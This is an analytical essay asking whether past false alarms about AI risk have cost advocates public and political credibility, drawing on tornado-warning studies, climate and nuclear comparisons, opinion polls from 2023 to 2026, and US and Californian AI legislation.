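About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to compare casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for each tornado's strength and how much warning people had. They estimated that areas where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between areas) would have 12%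 to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They also concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by warning more readily, because the extra false alarms would cancel out the benefit.

This is strong but indirect evidence that false alarms can be deadly. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may also be more dangerous for reasons their model leaves out.

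Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) got a different answer in *Cry Wolf Effect?* when they surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. They ran four online surveys in 2016 and compared the responses with each county's false-alarm record over the previous five years. In the average respondent's county, 87% or 88% of tornado warnings had been false. Respondents guessed about 39%, and their guesses did not correlate with the local record. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to report having gone to a safe place or collected supplies after a warning.

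People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Each extra percentage point in their estimate of the false alarm rate was associated with about 0.8% higher odds of acting, so someone who put the rate at 60% had about 38% higher odds than someone who put it at 20%. The likely reason is that people who take warnings seriously also notice and remember false alarms, since it is hard to believe that false alarms encourage people to take shelter.

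In the survey, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning after a false alarm, though 44% said they would be more critical of it. These are predictions, and people may act differently when they hear a siren. An effect would also have been hard to detect in this survey because false-alarm rates were high nearly everywhere, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false.

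Other surveys that Lim and colleagues review found that false alarms do discourage people from taking shelter. In one of them, Ripberger and colleagues found that both false alarms and tornadoes that arrived without a warning lowered trust in the National Weather Service. Forecasters who withhold warnings to protect their reputation can therefore damage it too.

An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had students act as a company that salts roads to stop ice forming. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that the 354 students paid $1,000 in play money each time they salted and $5,000 if the temperature fell below freezing on an untreated road. Some had a computer program that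 recommended when to salt. At the normal setting, 29 of its 45 recommendations were false alarms (64%), while at a more cautious setting 38 of 56 were (68%).

Students who received the nine extra false alarms trusted the warnings less, followed the advice less often and earned less money. The effect was moderate. The advice was still worth following overall, because salting on all 56 occasions would have cost $56,000 and avoided 18 penalties worth $90,000. Reducing false alarms slightly below the normal level made no significant difference, and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, presumably because the program then missed more freezing nights. Showing students the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms.

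The evidence suggests that false alarms have a moderate effect, which depends on whether people notice them. UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) reports that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective at getting people to prepare. People certainly notice a siren, and in the town of Carnation, where one has sounded falsely many times, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. More than half of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed also said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before acting.

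### From weather warnings to AI warnings

A little extra scepticism need not do as much damage in AI policy as it can when a tornado is minutes away and waiting to learn more can be fatal, because it is often sensible to wait when someone proposes a law about AI.

Tornado warnings differ from AI warnings in other ways too. A tornado warning comes from a known agency and names a place and a time, and by evening everyone knows whether it was right. The average county in the survey by Lim and colleagues had about 13 tornado warnings in five years. The three AI warnings came from different people over a similar period and didn't specify when the harm would occur, so nobody can work out a false-alarm rate from them. A household can also respond to a tornado warning by going to the basement for half an hour, whereas AI advocates mostly want governments and companies to do something expensive, and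 an ordinary reader has no way to comply.

These differences suggest that people learn less from the outcomes of AI warnings than from those of weather warnings, but advocates' reputations may still suffer. If people guess that the false-alarm rate for storm warnings in their own county is 39% when it is 87%, few will know what FLI wrote in the pause letter. Most will rely on other people's accounts of it, and a columnist who calls the letter a failed prophecy could harm its signatories more than three uneventful years.

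### Climate catastrophe and nuclear war

Forecasts of climate catastrophe are a closer match to AI warnings because they also concern unprecedented disasters. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed a set of these forecasts and pointed out that people only ever see them fail.

Rode and Fischbeck found that catastrophic climate forecasts had a smaller presence online when they mentioned uncertainty, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. The public is therefore likely to hear the boldest forecasts, from people who know less than scientists, and may blame scientists when the dates pass. Something similar happened with GPT-2, when OpenAI wrote that it was unsure of its decision to withhold the full model and newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. But Rode and Fischbeck's finding is about which forecasts spread, and doesn't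 show how much trust climate scientists lost when other people's deadlines passed.

Campaigners against nuclear weapons have also spent decades warning of a catastrophe that has not happened. In 1983, 38 years after Hiroshima, the film *The Day After* showed a nuclear war destroying an American town. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the films that succeeded in mobilising the public, along with *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary on climate change. Decades without the catastrophe had evidently not led everyone to dismiss the warning.

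The comparison with nuclear weapons makes the AI advocates' position look stronger than it is, though. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and Trippenbach and colleagues note that millions of people in 1983 remembered other cities being bombed in the Second World War. AI has caused nothing comparable, so people who doubt the danger have more reason to treat each year without a disaster as evidence against it.

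### Experiments on AI warnings

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether reminders of past AI warnings make people trust new ones less. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could remind a random half of their participants about GPT-2 or the pause letter, show everyone a new warning, and compare how much each half trusted it. Without such a test, there is only indirect evidence on whether past alarms have damaged the credibility of AI risk advocates.

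The best experiments on AI warnings address a different complaint, that talk of distant catastrophes distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American and 1,500 were British. Each saw either no headlines or five headlines on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits.

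The headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was only borderline significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test with more people. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe.

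New warnings still affected these participants, even after the publicity for the pause letter and the extinction statement a year earlier. But nobody ran the same experiment in 2022, before that publicity, so the headlines might once have had a larger effect. The participants also answered straight after reading, so the experiment can't show whether they still cared a week later.

The result also does not rule out distraction among the people who set budgets and write laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but says the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention is still unknown.

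A much smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

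People who had heard many earlier warnings were thus harder to impress. A false-alarm effect would explain this, but so would their already knowing the arguments. The audience had chosen to attend and was worried before the talk, so the result shows little about the wider public.

### Public concern from 2023 to 2026

Polls show changes over time more clearly, as long as the pollster keeps the same wording. In April 2023, days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% in another YouGov (2023) poll that November. It had fallen to 36% by around the start of December 2024, according to MarketingProfs.

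Roose made his remark that same December, so he may have been describing a real change. A false-alarm effect could produce a ten-point fall in twenty months, but so could a frightening story dropping out of the news. The figure rose again in 2025, from 37% in March to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). Attention can return with the next big news story, whereas people who have decided that the warners are unreliable should be slower to change their minds. The rise therefore fits fading attention somewhat better than lost trust. The rise is less certain than the fall, however, because the June poll had a margin of error of about four points.

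The table also uses figures from two other organisations, which have asked broader questions about AI since 2023. The Pew Research Center figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and the Gallup figures come from *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Share of Americans who | 2023 | In between | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| are concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% in April | 36% in late 2024 | 43% in June 2025 |
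| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 52% | 50% in 2025 | 52% in June 2026 |
| think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |

None of these questions shows a lasting fall in concern. Pew's total stayed nearly constant, but the trend differed by age. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. If any group grew tired of AI warnings, it was the older one, but Pew asked about AI in daily life, and many of these people may just have got used to AI.

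Political differences in concern about AI are harder to explain by false alarms. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about extinction in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. Both groups had lived through the same warnings and the same absence of disaster, so a loss of trust caused by the outcome alone should have shown up in both. Party politics probably had more to do with the change.

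Other polls in September 2026 used different wording and found even more concern. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". That statement is easier to agree with than YouGov's, so the higher figure does not prove a rise. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports a lower share from a poll earlier that month. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) links such findings to recent warnings from people in the industry. Those warnings may not have caused the concern, but they clearly had not ended it.

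People can worry about AI without trusting those who warn about it, for example because a chatbot gave them dangerous advice or because their employer is replacing staff. In Pew's survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. The polls are good evidence that Americans still worry about AI, but much weaker evidence that they believe the advocates.

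### Worry without urgency

Many people who tell pollsters that AI could kill everyone seem calm about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Because 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% thought it was likely and ranked AI that high.

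Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise people against AI risks, offer several reasons why a voter might agree that AI is dangerous and then do nothing about it. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes large, and struggle to connect a machine takeover with their own lives. These reasons would apply even to the first warning someone ever heard. Hearing too many empty warnings could produce the same inaction, so an advocate could easily mistake it for a false-alarm effect.

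When they tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the most effective. Extinction's low ranking is consistent with their explanations, but it does not rule out weariness from earlier alarms, because they did not ask whether respondents remembered any earlier warnings. Their claim that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks dates from November 2025, before the September 2026 polls.

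Voters give AI risk low priority, and Trippenbach and colleagues note that officials and organised interests mostly decide subjects that voters don't care much about. The crying-wolf accusation could therefore do real damage by persuading a few dozen people in government, which no national poll would detect.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 was the main legislative test of the advocates' case in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. Opponents argued mostly that it would drive companies out of California, burden people who build on open models and regulate a matter that should be left to Congress.

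Some opponents came closer to the crying-wolf accusation. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrated ones. But a risk can be hypothetical even if no one has ever raised a false alarm about it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had made a similar objection to the pause letter on the day it appeared, too early for its warnings to have proved false.

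Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and that it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His concern that the bill left out dangerous models suggests he did not think the advocates had cried wolf.

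Politicians don't always give their real reasons in veto messages. Newsom also mentioned how many leading AI companies were based in California, and those companies had lobbied him hard. If he had an unstated motive, the industry's value to the state is a more obvious candidate than the memory of GPT-2.

### Federal policy in 2025

The accusation was more prominent in Washington, where the White House adviser David Sacks made it in a post in August 2025. But the administration had already made its main decisions on AI by then. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and in July the administration published its AI Action Plan, which treated AI as a race that America had to win.

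Sacks's post therefore defended a policy that already existed. He had been in his job since the start of the administration and may have made the same argument in private, so it could still have influenced the policy. But the administration publicly justified the policy by citing growth and competition with China, and those reasons would have applied equally if nobody had ever issued a false alarm about AI. A government that believes a rival will build a dangerous technology first has a reason to hurry even if it accepts every warning.

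Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the direction of American policy to the technology lobby's power and the administration's inclinations. They also mention new political funds set up to elect candidates opposed to AI regulation, modelled on a successful effort by the cryptocurrency industry. As campaigners for regulation, they have an interest in blaming their opponents' money rather than their own side's mistakes. Still, money and ideology are enough to explain the policy without the three earlier warnings.

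The accusation may have had a smaller effect by making it respectable for officials to ignore advocates they already wanted to ignore. That would be hard to detect, because those officials would have made the same decisions without it.

### Laws and orders that favoured the advocates

AI risk advocates won some policy fights after 2024, which would be unlikely if officials had stopped listening to them. In July 2025, for example, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But child-safety groups and state politicians who wanted to keep their powers also opposed the ban, so the vote is weak evidence of the advocates' own standing.

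California's next law is better evidence. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York followed in December 2025 with a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both laws address dangers that critics had called science fiction. Both are also milder than SB 1047, and a sceptic could argue that advocates with more credibility would have won stricter laws. That can't be tested, but the milder terms also addressed the companies' complaints about cost.

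Advocates also had setbacks. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling officials to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. Europe's AI Act is poor evidence for or against a loss of credibility, because the European Commission proposed it before the warnings of 2023.

The Trump administration then changed course in June 2026, with its voluntary testing scheme and its order restricting Anthropic's newest models. Many of its officials had spent the previous year dismissing AI safety, so this is the best evidence that earlier false alarms did not prevent a response. But they were responding to hacking abilities that their own experts could test. Officials may be much less receptive to warnings about something nobody can test yet, such as a system that escapes human control.

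By September, some members of Congress were using language close to the pause letter's. Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen said the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams. More than three years had passed since the letter without an AI catastrophe, but a senator could still say this without embarrassment.

### Distrust of companies and of advocates

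Americans have lost some trust in companies that use AI, which is different from losing trust in people who warn about AI. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025 but still more than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot.

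Some of this distrust may extend to the warnings, because several of the best-known ones, such as the extinction statement and the Mythos announcement, came partly or wholly from the companies. A person who thinks company leaders lie to raise their valuations has reason to doubt what they say about danger, even if none of their predictions has failed. Independent researchers who say the same thing may then lose credibility too.

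Distrust of companies can just as easily help independent advocates, who argue that companies should not check their own work. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Since 74% distrusted company leaders, at least 60% must have held both views, and their distrust had not led them to conclude that the danger was invented.

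CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, which goes further than FLI's pause letter did.

These polls covered companies and their leaders, not the Future of Life Institute, academic researchers or campaigners such as Holly Elmore. Agreement with a group's proposals is only a rough guide to its reputation, since people can want independent safety tests without having heard of anyone who campaigns for them. To find out whether the pause letter reduced trust in its signatories, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question about them before March 2023 and afterwards.
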